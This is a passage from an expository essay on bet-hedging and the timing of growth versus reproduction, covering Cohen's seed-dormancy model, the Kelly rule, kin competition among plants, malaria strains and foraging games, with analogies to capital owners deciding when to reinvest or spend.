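In the example, G is about 0.99. The expected size after a century is still 12 times the starting size, but most of that comes from unlikely histories with far more than fifty good years. A single year with a growth rate of zero ends the lineage, however good the other years are.

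Many risks lie between these extremes. Koshkin and colleagues use an approximation in which selection favours the type with the larger value of

m − ρσ²/(2m),

where m is the mean of individual success, σ² is its variance, and ρ is the correlation between individuals. In the example, this falls below 1 once ρ exceeds about 0.68. A fire that burns scattered patches can lower the correlation, while one that burns a whole hillside can raise it.

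A lineage can therefore gain by accepting a lower average return in exchange for less variation between generations, which biologists call bet-hedging.

### Seeds that stay in the soil

The classic example is the desert annual, which leaves some of its seeds dormant even in a year when others germinate. Cohen modelled this in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), five years before his model of the switch from leaves to seeds. In a simple version, a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year. Each germinating seed yields Y new seeds in a good year, which has probability p, and nothing in a bad year. All the dormant seeds survive. The number of seeds then multiplies by 1 − g + gY in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one, so

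ln G = p ln(1 + g(Y − 1)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − g).

Germinating more seeds raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best fraction the two effects cancel:

p(Y − 1)/(1 + g(Y − 1)) = (1 − p)/(1 − g).

Solving for g gives

g = (pY − 1)/(Y − 1).

If half the years are good and Y is 10, the best fraction is 4/9, or 0.44.

| Fraction germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Yearly average | Geometric mean |
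|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.50 |
| 0.44 | 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 1.48 |
| 0.90 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Germinating every seed gives the highest average number of seeds, but the lineage dies out in the first bad year. It has a one in 1,024 chance of lasting ten years. If it does, each original seed will have become ten billion, and this rare outcome is why the average is so high.

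If dormant seeds can die in the soil, a type that never germinated would also die out, as Rees (1994) points out. If they survive the year with probability s, the best fraction of seeds to germinate becomes (pY − s)/(Y − s). At s = 0.8 it is 0.46, barely higher than before. When the yield is large, the best fraction is close to p whatever s is.

Dormancy can be worthwhile even if plants produce some seeds in bad years. Some dormancy is best only if the harmonic mean of the yields, 1/(p/Y + (1 − p)/b), is below s, the fraction of dormant seeds that survive each year. Here p is the probability of a good year, and Y and b are the yields in good and bad years. With b = 0.5 in the example, the harmonic mean is 0.95. If every dormant seed survives, the plant should keep about 6% of its seeds dormant. If a tenth of dormant seeds die each year, all its seeds should germinate.

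A cue about the coming year reduces the need to hedge. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extends the model to organisms that receive some information before they commit. Suppose half of all autumns are wet, and a good year follows 80% of the wet ones and 20% of the dry ones. The same formula gives a germination fraction of 78% after a wet autumn and 11% after a dry one, and the lineage grows 2.02-fold a year instead of 1.67-fold.

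Spreading seeds over several places also helps. If a plant divides its seeds between two sites whose good and bad years are independent, the best strategy is for 70% of them to germinate, and the lineage then grows 2.37-fold a year. Dispersal and dormancy are partial substitutes because both prevent one bad year in one place from destroying all the seeds.

Breeding repeatedly is another hedge, because surviving adults can breed again after a year in which all the young die. Munch compares a single-breeding type and a repeat breeder that grow equally fast in normal years. Suppose juvenile survival falls by 90% one year in five, and surviving adults normally make up half of the repeat breeder's numbers. The bad years then cut the single-breeding type's long-run growth rate by 37%, but the repeat breeder's by only 11%.

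### The gambler's version

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, asked how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that comes up again and again. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f of all the money, wins b for every unit staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake. The money multiplies by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. The fraction that makes it grow fastest in the long run is

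f = (p(b + 1) − 1)/b,

now known as the Kelly rule. A germinating seed that yields Y seeds has made a net gain of Y − 1. Putting b = Y − 1 into the Kelly rule gives (pY − 1)/(Y − 1), which is Cohen's germination fraction. Dormant seeds correspond to the money that the gambler keeps back.

Kelly also worked out how much advance information raises the growth rate. In the seed example, using the wet or dry autumn as a cue raises the logarithm of the growth rate by 0.19, which is exactly the amount of information, as defined in information theory, that the autumn gives about the year.

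The geometric mean describes long-term growth in a large population, but it can mislead about the chance of surviving for a given period. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals that left whole numbers of offspring. They compared three populations with the same geometric mean, 0.775. The yearly growth rate was 0.8 or 0.75 in the first, 0.6 or 1.0 in the second, and 0.5 or 1.2 in the third. After about 15 generations, the third, most variable population was the most likely to have survived. All three were shrinking, and only large swings could produce a run of years good enough to delay extinction.

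In another example from Okabe and colleagues, a bet-hedger was more likely than a specialist to survive the first 30 generations and slightly less likely to survive beyond 40. The differences were so small that they needed a million simulations to confirm them. When they modelled parents that could divide their young between a safe habitat and a better but riskier one, dividing them did improve survival, though the best division depended on the number of generations compared. They still regard the geometric mean as a useful guide.

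### When the season may end early

How long a plant keeps making leaves is a similar bet when the length of the season is uncertain. Suppose the plant produces one unit of material per unit of size per unit of time (k = 1), and the season is equally likely to end at any time from 6 to 14.

If seasons end independently for different plants, selection favours the highest average crop. The plant should then grow until the expected time remaining falls to 1/k, the same rule as for a season of known length but with expected time in place of actual time. It therefore switches to reproduction at time 12, when one unit remains on average. If the season were known to last 10, the best time to switch would be 9. The switch is later here because seasons that last until time 9 end, on average, after time 10. But three-quarters of seasons end before time 12, and the plant leaves no seed in any of them.

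If the season ends for everyone at once, that schedule drives the lineage extinct. The plant has to start making seeds before time 6, the earliest the season can end. King and Roughgarden, in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982), found that when season length is random, the schedule with the highest geometric mean can include a long period in which the plant both grows and reproduces. Koshkin and colleagues' equations for this schedule give the following results for a plant that starts at size 1.

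| Schedule | Average seed | Geometric mean | Seasons without seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 12, the best for the average | 40,700 | 0 | 75% |
| Switch at 9 | 12,700 | 0 | 38% |
| Switch just before 6, the best single switch for the geometric mean | 1,600 | 1,190 | None |
| Graded schedule | 12,400 | 2,520 | None |

Under the graded schedule, the plant puts everything into growth until just before time 6, then makes a small batch of seeds as insurance. From time 6.1 it grows and makes seeds at once, and the share of production that goes to seeds rises from 14% to 56%. From time 11.2 it makes only seeds. The mixed period raises the geometric mean to more than double what a single switch can achieve, because the plant already has some seed and can keep growing for the longer seasons. Koshkin and colleagues suspect that the first batch is an artefact of the sharp line between safe and risky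 dates, and that with a smoother distribution the plant would go directly from growth to the mixed period.

Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, also found that a plant maximizing its expected yield should grow as fast as possible to a certain size and then switch completely to reproduction. A plant maximizing the expected logarithm of its yield should usually have a long period of both growth and reproduction. This lowers its average crop but also reduces variation and the risk of extinction.

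The early start occurs because maximizing the expected logarithm of the crop gives more weight to seasons with small crops than maximizing the plain average does. If a small change in the schedule changes the crop y_i in each kind of season i, which has probability p_i, the expected logarithm changes by the sum of (p_i/y_i) × (change in y_i). In Cohen's seed model, good years have a true probability of one half, but at the best germination fraction they get only the weight they would have if they came one year in ten. At those odds, a germinating seed yields one seed on average, no more than a dormant one.

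The title of Yoh Iwasa's 1991 paper, "Pessimistic plant", describes such a schedule well. According to KAKEN's *Theoretical Studies of Schedules Concerning Life History and Behavior*, a grant summary of Iwasa's work in 1989 and 1990, the kind of randomness also determines whether a plant gains from adjusting its growth to conditions during the season.

### Partly shared luck and crowded seedlings

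Koshkin and colleagues use one model to cover the cases between shared and independent luck. They assume selection maximizes the average of y^α, where y is the seed crop, α is 1 − ρ, and ρ is the correlation between lifetimes. When lifetimes are independent, α is 1 and selection maximizes the plain average. As α approaches 0, maximizing this quantity approaches maximizing the geometric mean. For values between 0 and 1, the best schedule can include a mixed period of growth and reproduction if the range of possible endings is wide enough. The less correlated the lifetimes, the later the plant should mature, and the more of its production should go to growth during the mixed period.

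Crowding among seedlings can change the answer in either direction. If the ground has room for only a few of them, α can be negative. The plant should then start reproducing early, and if the limit is severe enough, it should switch completely to reproduction because further growth gains too little. In one example, with a safe period of 40 days and up to 80 risky ones, the mixed period disappears when α falls below about −3.5.

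Each seed can also be worth more in a large crop. Animals that eat seeds may take a smaller share of a big crop, and rodents may disperse it more efficiently. If this effect is strong enough, α exceeds 1, and the plant should grow for a long time and then switch completely to reproduction, even though it will often leave no offspring.

### How much uncertainty it takes

Wenk and Falster list random environments as one of two general explanations for graded schedules, along with nonlinear costs and returns. Random environments were also long the standard explanation for annual insect colonies that raise workers and sexuals at the same time. In 1978 George Oster and Edward Wilson argued that random variation would always favour raising both at once. Mitesser and colleagues tested this argument in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* by varying the season length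 in their colony model and maximizing the geometric mean.

Moderate variation in season length only moved the switch earlier. A colony with an average season of 50 foraging days should still switch completely from workers to sexuals if the season is equally likely to last anywhere from 40 to 60 days. When the range widened to between 35 and 65 days, the best schedule was to produce workers alone, then a short burst of sexuals, then a mix of both, and finally sexuals alone. With normally distributed seasons, which include some very short ones, the overlap between worker and sexual production appeared at lower variation and rose more smoothly.

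A clean switch already hedges against an early end to the season, since the colony raises only sexuals for a week or more before the expected end. A season that ends a few days early leaves fewer sexuals, but still some. Whether a mixed period is justified therefore depends on how widely the end dates vary compared with the length of this final phase. Mitesser and colleagues note that productive colonies with long-lived workers have a short final phase, so less variation is enough to justify a mixed period. A longer average season makes no difference, because it only extends the growth phase.

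Mitesser and colleagues used German weather and flowering records, some going back to 1947, to estimate how much season length varies for the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*. It varied by at most about 10%, or five foraging days. Colonies near Würzburg produced workers and sexuals together for about 11 days, but their model predicts no overlap if season lengths are evenly spread, and less than five days if they follow a normal distribution. Bet-hedging is therefore a poor explanation for the overlap in these bees, and Mitesser and colleagues suggest that a limit on how fast queens lay eggs may be one reason for it.

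*Evolution of alternative insect life histories in stochastic seasonal environments* describes a similar threshold in insects that can fit either one or two generations into a year. A summer generation can breed at once or produce young that stay dormant until spring. Breeding at once is best when season length varies little, but beyond a certain level of variation the best strategy shifts sharply towards dormancy. Dormancy lowers average success but protects the lineage when summer ends early.

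### Hedging in the Sonoran Desert

Desert annuals face much larger swings than Bavarian bees. Lawrence Venable's *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals* (2007) used 22 years of counts to compare ten species that grow together in the Sonoran Desert in Arizona. The species whose seed yields varied most from year to year germinated the smallest fractions of their seeds, as Cohen's model predicts. Okabe and colleagues also cite earlier field tests that support a related prediction: a larger fraction should germinate where rain is more reliable.

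In *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014), Jennifer Gremer and Venable used the long-term records to build population models for 12 species and calculated how each would do with different germination fractions. Delayed germination was bet-hedging in all 12, because it lowered average yearly growth but raised long-run growth. The germination fractions that did best in the models closely matched those in the field, but only when the models included crowding among seedlings.

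This makes the Sonoran plants one of the best-documented cases of bet-hedging, but it also complicates the explanation. A dormant seed avoids competition from the many seeds that germinate together, as well as the risk of drought, so some of the dormancy would be worthwhile even if every year had the same weather.

Other cases are harder to establish. A biologist has to show that a trait lowers average success but raises the geometric mean in the conditions under which it evolved. Both require many years of data, and the disasters that matter most may be rare. If one year in 20 is a disaster, a ten-year study has a 60% chance of recording none, in which case dormancy will look like a waste. Dormant seeds may also be waiting for a cue that researchers haven't identified, rather than hedging. Mitesser and colleagues cite a review of solitary insects by Keith Hopper, which found the evidence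 for bet-hedging weak or doubtful for most of the traits biologists had attributed to it. The theory of geometric-mean fitness is much more secure than most claims that a particular trait evolved as a hedge.

### Agents that would not hedge

Selection favours hedging because a lineage has to survive every year in sequence, and whatever it loses in one year cannot multiply in the next. That gives an agent no reason to value each unit less when it has more of them. Suppose an agent's values are linear in resources, so that spending a thousand units on its terminal values is a thousand times as good as spending one. If it can take Cohen's bet ten times and then spend what it has, staking everything each time gives an expected 9.8 million units for each starting unit, compared with 27,000 under the Kelly rule. The agent should stake everything, although it will end with nothing in 1,023 cases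 out of 1,024. If it instead followed the Kelly rule and won half its bets, it would end with 165 units for each starting unit.

Among lineages, or investors whose share of the world's wealth depends on their returns, those that stake everything soon disappear in almost every possible sequence of outcomes. Selection therefore favors a different policy from the one that maximizes expected value, even at the same odds. If there is no last bet, an agent that values resources linearly and always stakes everything is certain to lose it all eventually, and like the owner who always waits, it never spends anything.

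Agents who gain less satisfaction from each extra unit they spend have their own reason to hedge. As before, η is the percentage by which a 1% rise in spending lowers marginal utility. An agent facing Cohen's bet should stake 89% of its resources if η is ½, 44% if it is 1 and 17% if it is 2. The Kelly rule best serves the agent's own values only when η is 1. At η = ½, the agent stakes so much that its holdings do not grow in the long run, because a win multiplies them by nine and a loss divides them by nine.

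The same difference affects when an owner should stop accumulating. Suppose an owner has machines that return 5% a year and cannot be sold, and its last chance to spend is equally likely to come at any time between 40 and 120 years from now. If its values are linear in the total it manages to spend, it should reinvest everything until year 80 and accept an even chance of never spending anything. If they depend on the logarithm of that total, it should start spending in about year 38, before the earliest possible end. It should spend all its returns for about seven years, reinvest part of them until year 64, and then spend all of them again.

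## How competitors change each other's timing

When plants share light and soil, each one's growth reduces what its neighbours gain from a new leaf. Each plant's best time to switch from growth to seed production therefore depends on when its neighbours switch. Biologists can look for a single best schedule only when an individual's success does not depend on what others do, as Riechert and Hammerstein (1983) explain in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*; otherwise they need game theory.

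A schedule that is best for everyone may still not last. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and nine years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve nine years. The same can happen in plants without any reasoning, because a type that gains at its neighbours' expense leaves more seeds than they do and becomes common.

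Theorists therefore look for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Let E(J, I) be the payoff from playing strategy J against strategy I. In Riechert and Hammerstein's statement of the test, I is stable if every alternative J meets one of two conditions:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I).
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Under the second condition, newcomers that do as well as the established type while they are rare must do worse than it once they start to meet one another.

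In 1978 M. Mirmirani and George Oster, in *Competition, kin selection, and evolutionary stable strategies*, treated the switch from growing leaves to making seeds as a game between two plants. Each plant's strategy was its schedule for the whole season, and they used Pontryagin's principle to find schedules that were best replies to each other. They also considered relatedness, since neighbouring plants are often relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that reduces its bearer's offspring by c and increases a relative's by b can spread if rb > c, where r is their relatedness. By analogy, they gave each plant an "inclusive" fitness that took account of its relative's seeds as well as its own.

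Day and Taylor showed that this method is not valid in general. A plant with a rare gene may have neighbours with two copies of the gene, one copy or none, and the frequency of each mixture can depend on the schedule the gene produces. A single figure for relatedness leaves this out. But if the gene changes the schedule only slightly, relatedness is enough to tell whether the gene will spread. Mirmirani and Oster's results still hold because their calculations used only the conditions for such small changes.

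### One date for the plant, another for the patch

Day and Taylor extended the game to any number of plants. In their model, plants compete only with others in the same patch, and because seeds do not travel far, plants in a patch are often related. A plant of size y in a patch where the average size is ȳ produces

y − αȳ

units of material per unit of time. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the plants reduce one another's production. If α is zero, this is the simplest model with k = 1, and a plant should switch when one unit of time is left.

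Late in the season, when all the plants are making seeds, an extra unit of leaf lets a plant make one more unit of seed per unit of time. It also raises the average size in a patch of n plants by 1/n, which lowers each plant's rate of seed production by α/n, or α across the patch. With τ units of time left, the leaf therefore adds τ to the plant's own crop before this loss, but only (1 − α)τ to the crop of the whole patch. The patch produces the most seed if every plant switches from growth to seeds when (1 − α)τ = 1. In a large patch, though, a plant bears almost none of the loss its extra leaf causes, so it gains by growing until τ is close to 1.

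Relatedness determines where the stable switch falls between these dates. Let r̄ be the average relatedness of a plant to the members of its patch, including itself. If a gene adds one unit to its bearer's size, it adds r̄ units to the average size that the bearer faces, because some of the other plants carry it too. A unit of growth is then worth (1 − r̄α)τ to the gene's bearers. They should grow until this falls to 1, so the switch comes at

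t\* = T − 1/(1 − r̄α).

Day and Taylor also proved that the stable schedule has no mixed period. Both higher relatedness and stronger competition make the switch earlier.

To see what rivalry costs, suppose each plant starts at size 1. Everyone's size grows at the rate 1 − α until the switch. If r̄ is close to zero, the plants switch with one unit of time left, and each makes

(1 − α) e^((1−α)(T−1))

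units of seed. If they all switch on the date that is best for the patch, they have 1/(1 − α) units of time left. Each then makes its own weight in seed, which is e^((1−α)T − 1). Dividing the rivals' crop by the cooperators' crop gives

(1 − α) e^α.

The share does not depend on the season's length, provided the cooperators have time to grow at all. The table also includes patches of two plants, calculated with the full formula for t\*.

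| Plants in the patch | r̄ | Time left at the switch, α = 0.5 | Share of the cooperative crop | Time left at the switch, α = 0.8 | Share of the cooperative crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many, unrelated | Near 0 | 1.00 | 82% | 1.00 | 45% |
| Two, unrelated | 0.50 | 1.33 | 93% | 1.67 | 65% |
| Two full siblings | 0.75 | 1.60 | 98% | 2.50 | 82% |
| Any number, genetically identical | 1 | 2.00 | 100% | 5.00 | 100% |

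With α = 0.8 and a season of length 10, the cooperators stop growing at time 5, at a size of 2.7, and each makes 2.7 units of seed. The rivals grow until time 9 and reach a size of 6.0, but each makes only 1.2 units. But a single plant that kept growing until time 9 in a large cooperative patch would make about 30 units of seed, 11 times as much as its neighbours. Its descendants would spread until late switching was normal and no longer gave an advantage.

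Many unrelated plants competing with one another switch from growth to reproduction with one unit of time left, just as a plant with no competitors does. Competition makes an earlier switch better for the group, but selection among unrelated plants does not produce one.

If a patch has a fixed supply of some input, growth can fail to raise the group's total production at all. Suppose nitrogen limits production to an average of one unit per plant per unit of time, and larger plants take a proportionally larger share, so that a plant of size y produces y/ȳ, where ȳ is the average size. The patch would then produce the most seed if every plant made seeds from the start. But in a large patch of unrelated plants, each gains by growing until the time left in the season equals ȳ, which is also the time an average plant takes to produce its own weight. In a season of length 10, plants that start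 at size 1 grow until time 4.5 and make 5.5 units of seed each instead of 10.

The plants in Day and Taylor's model follow inherited schedules and cannot respond to their neighbours during the season. Day and Taylor note that allowing responses makes the problem much harder. Owners of capital can watch one another and make agreements or threats, so they may do better or worse than these plants.

### The tragedy of the commons

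Ecologists call this kind of wasteful growth a tragedy of the commons, the name Garrett Hardin gave in 1968 to the overuse of shared resources such as pasture. Tree trunks are an example. A trunk makes hardly any sugar, but a short tree among tall ones gets little light. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, they could capture the same light and put more into seeds. But any tree that then grew taller would shade the rest.

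The same may happen with roots. Cabal (2022) traces the idea to a 1999 model by Zhang and colleagues, in which competing plants would have had higher yields with fewer roots. Gersani and colleagues reported this overgrowth in soybeans in 2001, but Cabal calls the idea controversial.

Much of the dispute is about experiments done in pots. To compare a plant that has a competitor with one that does not, an experimenter might remove the divider between two pots so that both plants can use all the soil. Each plant then has more soil to explore and may grow more roots for that reason alone. *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* reports no extra root growth in experiments that used mesh dividers and controlled for soil volume and nutrient concentration. This does not settle the matter, because no pot experiment can hold everything constant. Yamawo (2026), in *Kin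 discrimination in plants*, points out that nutrient concentration is the amount of nutrients divided by soil volume, so changing one of the three always changes another.

Comparing genetic types avoids some of this difficulty, because every plant can have exactly one neighbour. *Discovering cooperative traits in crop plants* describes a study by Wuest and colleagues, who grew 98 genotypes of the small weed *Arabidopsis* beside plants of their own type and beside ten other types. Some genotypes grew well beside any neighbour. But among genotypes of similar vigour, those that put more into roots did better beside other types and worse beside their own, as the tragedy of the commons requires.

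### Siblings and strangers in the same pot

If relatedness favours restraint, plants that can recognise their relatives might compete less with them. Dudley and File (2007), in *Kin recognition in an annual plant*, reported the first direct evidence of such recognition. Sea rocket plants (*Cakile edentula*), which grow on sandy beaches, put more of their growth into roots when they shared a pot with strangers, but not with siblings.

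Many similar experiments followed. Yamawo counts 66 species tested for a response to relatives or to other parts of the same plant, of which 54 responded in some way. The response often depends on conditions. *Arabidopsis* seedlings grew more side roots next to plants from a different population, but only when nutrients were below 75% of what they needed. In white clover, flower heads grew heavier when plants had more neighbours, but only among siblings. Among non-siblings, crowding led to longer leaf stalks, which help a plant compete for light. This is close to the trade-off in the model, with siblings putting more into reproduction and strangers more into competitive growth.

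Even if plants recognise their relatives, selection may not have favoured helping them. To show that it has, researchers have to measure how a plant's restraint affects both its own offspring and its relatives' offspring, and Yamawo finds that many studies lack these measurements. Some results also conflict with the theory. Denim and Tweed's *When plant siblings play nice, everyone loses* (2009) describes a 2009 experiment by Milla and colleagues in which groups of siblings produced fewer fruits and seeds than groups of unrelated plants. In *Effects of soil fertility and toxicity on the performance of Chenopodium quinoa*, quinoa plants grew larger among kin than among non-kin, but without the reduced investment in roots that the theory predicts.

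*Reduced plant competition among kin can be explained by Jensen’s inequality* proposes that when siblings leave more seeds than unrelated plants, the reason may be that they are closer in size, rather than that they hold back. Suppose a plant's seed output is the square root of its size. Two plants of size 4 make four units of seed in total. If one grows to 7 and leaves the other at 1, their combined size is the same, but they make only about 3.65 units. Unrelated plants vary more in size, so a group of them can produce less seed even if no plant responds to its neighbours' identity. In the experiment, unrelated groups did worse than expected from how the same genotypes performed among kin, probably because of size differences.

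Jay Biernaskie's 2011 greenhouse experiment with the climbing vine *Ipomoea hederacea* bears directly on this objection, because it measured height, root mass and reproduction together. Groups of siblings from the same inbred line grew to more similar heights than mixed groups did. The two kinds of group had similar yields overall, but the mixed groups yielded less once Biernaskie adjusted for average height and height inequality. They also made fewer seeds per gram of root. Unequal height therefore does not explain the whole difference. The result is still only modest support for the model, since the difference in yield appeared only after the adjustment.

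Farmers grow Jerusalem artichokes from tubers, so they can plant many copies of the same genotype. *Genotype‐aggregated planting improves yield in Jerusalem artichoke (Helianthus tuberosus) due to self/non‐self‐discrimination* compared rows where two genotypes grew in separate blocks with rows where they alternated, and found higher yields in the blocks. Blocks also put plants of similar size next to each other, so the higher yield alone could reflect either restraint between plants of the same genotype or the smaller size differences between neighbors. The study also measured root growth and used size differences within pairs of plants to judge how strongly they competed.

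None of these experiments tests Day and Taylor's formula for the switch time. The plants in their model inherit an early switch because their ancestors usually grew among relatives, and do not recognise relatives themselves. A closer test would compare flowering dates between populations whose seeds fall near the parent and populations whose seeds travel far.

### Rival malaria strains

Malaria parasites face a trade-off between growth and reproduction inside a single animal. Most of the parasites in an infected mouse multiply in its red blood cells. A few develop into gametocytes, which cannot divide in the mouse but are the only form that can infect a mosquito. Gametocytes correspond to a plant's seeds, and the dividing parasites to its leaves. Typically, about 1% of malaria parasites are gametocytes at any one time.

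Many infections contain more than one strain, and theorists have made opposite predictions about how a strain should respond to a rival. Some predict that it should produce a larger share of gametocytes to make up for its reduced numbers, and others that it should produce a smaller share so that it multiplies faster and competes better for blood cells.

Wargo, de Roode and colleagues (2007), in *Transmission stage investment of malaria parasites in response to in-host competition*, tested both ideas with two strains of the rodent parasite *Plasmodium chabaudi*. Strain AJ reaches higher numbers and does more harm to the mouse than strain AS. The team infected 34 mice with a million AJ parasites, 34 with a million AS parasites, and 34 with a million of each strain. They then used genetic tests to count each strain's gametocytes separately.

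Both strains had fewer parasites and fewer gametocytes when they shared a mouse. But the share of parasites that were gametocytes, on average about 3% for AJ and 0.3% for AS, hardly changed. AJ kept the same share in both mouse breeds, while AS lowered its share in only one. Lowering it gave AS no competitive advantage, although it may have reduced its disadvantage.

Later work found clearer evidence of restraint. *Malaria and trypanosome transmission* explains that, in theory, a strain competes best when it makes fewer gametocytes, and cites a laboratory study in which parasites did this, *Competition and the evolution of reproductive restraint in malaria parasites* (2011). The best response may depend on how badly a strain is losing. A strong competitor has little need for restraint, while a very weak one may do best to make gametocytes before its rival crowds it out.

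Drug experiments support this pattern. A model in Schneider, Greischar and colleagues' *Adaptive plasticity in the gametocyte conversion rate of malaria parasites* (2018) predicted that parasites should invest less in gametocytes after small losses and more after large ones. The team killed different proportions of the dividing parasites with different drug doses, and the survivors responded as predicted. Data from earlier experiments, including some with competing strains, also fitted the pattern. This might explain Wargo's mixed results if AJ was too strong to need restraint and AS was under enough pressure to show it in one kind of mouse, but that explanation was proposed after the results were known.

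Competition between strains can also kill the host they are competing for. In Wargo's experiment, 14 of the 34 mice in the AJ group died, as did 3 in the AS group and 11 in the mixed group. A dead mouse can't infect mosquitoes, so both strains would benefit if neither harmed the mouse. But AJ outcompeted AS when they shared a mouse, and Wargo and colleagues conclude that such competition favours more harmful strains.

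### When rivals can take the stock

Neighbouring plants reduce each other's production without taking each other's leaves, but the incentives change when a rival can take what has already accumulated. *Beating your Neighbor to the Berry Patch* (Rogers 2021) begins with the strawberries in Rogers's garden, which people and birds eat while they are still sour, because anyone who waits for ripe ones gets none. The Barí of Venezuela, who fish by poisoning pools in a stream, face the same problem. A poisoned pool slowly refills with fish, but another village may get there first. Among the Aché of Paraguay, children pick garden produce so early that an anthropologist who had worked there for decades had never eaten a ripe watermelon.

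In Rogers's model, K + 1 foragers can visit a patch whose value v rises from 0 to 1 over the season. The first visitor takes everything, but if several arrive first at the same time, they share it. A forager can instead go fishing, which has a guaranteed return of c.

No single date for visiting is stable. If everyone waits until the patch is worth 0.8, a forager who goes slightly earlier gets nearly the full 0.8 instead of a share of it. Others then go earlier still. Once they arrive so early that a share is worth less than c, fishing is better. But if everyone fishes, a forager can again do well by waiting until the berries are ripe.

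The foragers can reach an equilibrium only by varying what they do at random. Let s(v) be the chance that a given forager has not visited by the time the patch is worth v. Someone who visits at that point gets v if none of the K others has come, so the expected payoff is v s(v)^K. At equilibrium, every choice must pay the same as fishing. Therefore

v s(v)^K = c, and s(v) = (c/v)^(1/K).

Nobody visits before the patch is worth c. A forager never visits with probability Q = c^(1/K), the value of s when the berries are fully ripe. If a ripe patch is worth 10 and fishing is worth 2, the results are as follows.

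| Number of foragers | Chance that each stays away | Chance that anyone harvests the patch | Average value when harvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 96% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 67% | 87% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 3.9 |

With more foragers, the patch is more likely to go to waste, and any harvest comes slightly later. Rogers calls these properties bizarre. They arise because each forager stays away so often when there are many others. Even with ten foragers, the berries are on average less than half ripe when someone picks them.

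On average, the five foragers earn 2 each, or 10 in total, which is what they would earn without the berry patch. If they agreed that one would wait for ripe berries while the other four fished, they would earn 18 in total.

The risk of losing the patch also matches its rate of growth. While the value v rises by a small amount dv, the chance that one of the K rivals comes is dv/v, whatever K is. If the berries are gaining 5% in value each day, the daily risk of losing them is about 5%. The earlier rule was to wait while a reward grows faster than the discount rate. Here the rivals' choices raise the discount rate until waiting no longer has an advantage.

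The equilibrium is not strictly an evolutionarily stable strategy, because random strategies very similar to it can always invade. But if Q is above one half, it resists foragers who always make the same choice, and Rogers's analysis suggests that a population will then stay close to it.

Rogers also tried the game on anthropology students, in two groups of five, using the payoffs in the table and paying three US cents per unit. Over 172 trials, the students went fishing 49% of the time. When they chose the patch, they most often went when it was worth barely more than fishing, and their average choice was 2.86. At the equilibrium, they would have fished 67% of the time and chosen an average of 4.7. As the model predicts, the students mixed fishing with early visits to the patch, but they competed for it more often and harvested it earlier than predicted.

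### Inputs and savings

Whether rivals accumulate resources for too long or too short a time depends on what they can take from one another. If they compete only for inputs such as light, nitrogen or blood cells, one that stops growing early leaves more for the others, so unrelated rivals grow for longer than is best for the group. If they can take what has been saved, waiting leaves more for others to take, so they use it up too early.

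Shared interests reduce both kinds of waste, one by making competitors spend earlier and the other by making them spend later. Plants surrounded by relatives should stop growing sooner than plants among strangers, and foragers who care about one another's harvest should let the berries ripen for longer. If rivals spend earlier when they cooperate, that is therefore evidence that they were competing for inputs, while spending later suggests that they had been afraid of losing their savings.

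For owners of capital, r̄ corresponds to how much each owner values what the others will spend their wealth on. Suppose many owners hold machines that return 5% a year before competition and cannot be sold, and each owner's growth reduces the others' returns with α = 0.5. The owners should reinvest until 20 years before the deadline if they care nothing for one another's aims, but only until 40 years before it if they all have the same aims. The indifferent owners achieve only 82% as much as those with the same aims. But if rivals can seize the machines, that risk is a reason to spend sooner, like any other risk of loss.

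## Why reproduction is not the same as spending

The main fault in the comparison between organisms and owners is that it pairs a plant's seeds with an owner's spending, when reproduction is how a lineage reinvests. Seeds are like the wheat a farmer sows, which becomes next year's crop, rather than the wheat he eats, which produces nothing more.

The annual plant with ten days before frost ends its season with about 12.6 grams of seed. If each gram grew into a gram of leaf the next spring, the lineage would make about 160 grams of seed in its second season and 2,000 in its third. An owner could follow the same schedule and get the same first harvest, but if it spent all of it on terminal values, it would have nothing left to start a second round. If it spent a tenth of every harvest and replanted the rest, after 50 rounds it would have about 0.5% as much as a rival that had replanted everything.

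The best switch date within a round is the same for the spender and the replanter, because both want the largest harvest. The plant models can therefore help an owner decide when to stop building up capital before a known deadline. However, they do not show that owners who spend will remain after many rounds. A plant's schedule stays common because its seeds inherit it, but spending produces no successors to inherit the owner's policy.

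The difference also explains why population growth is part of the discount rate for organisms but not for owners. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, give the example of an animal that can breed at age one and, with probability p, survives to breed again at age two. It has resources I to divide between the two ages, and using an amount x at either age gives it u(x) offspring. If every animal uses x at age one, the population multiplies each year by a factor G that satisfies

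G² = G u(x) + p u(I − x).

G is largest when

u′(x) = (p/G) u′(I − x).

An offspring produced at age two therefore counts for only p/G as much as one produced at age one. The p accounts for the risk of dying before age two, and the division by G is needed because an offspring born a year earlier has had time to produce G offspring of its own. If u is the square root function and half the animals survive the year, the best plan uses 80% of the resources at age one in a constant population and 94% in a population that doubles every year. An owner does not have this reason to spend early, because enjoying a concert this year does not produce more concerts next year.

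### Two investors

Economists have studied competition between agents who do consume. Ramsey ended his 1928 article on saving by predicting that society would divide into two classes. The thrifty would reach Bliss, and the improvident would live at subsistence level. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a version of this for households that differ in patience and cannot borrow. After a finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others have only their wages.

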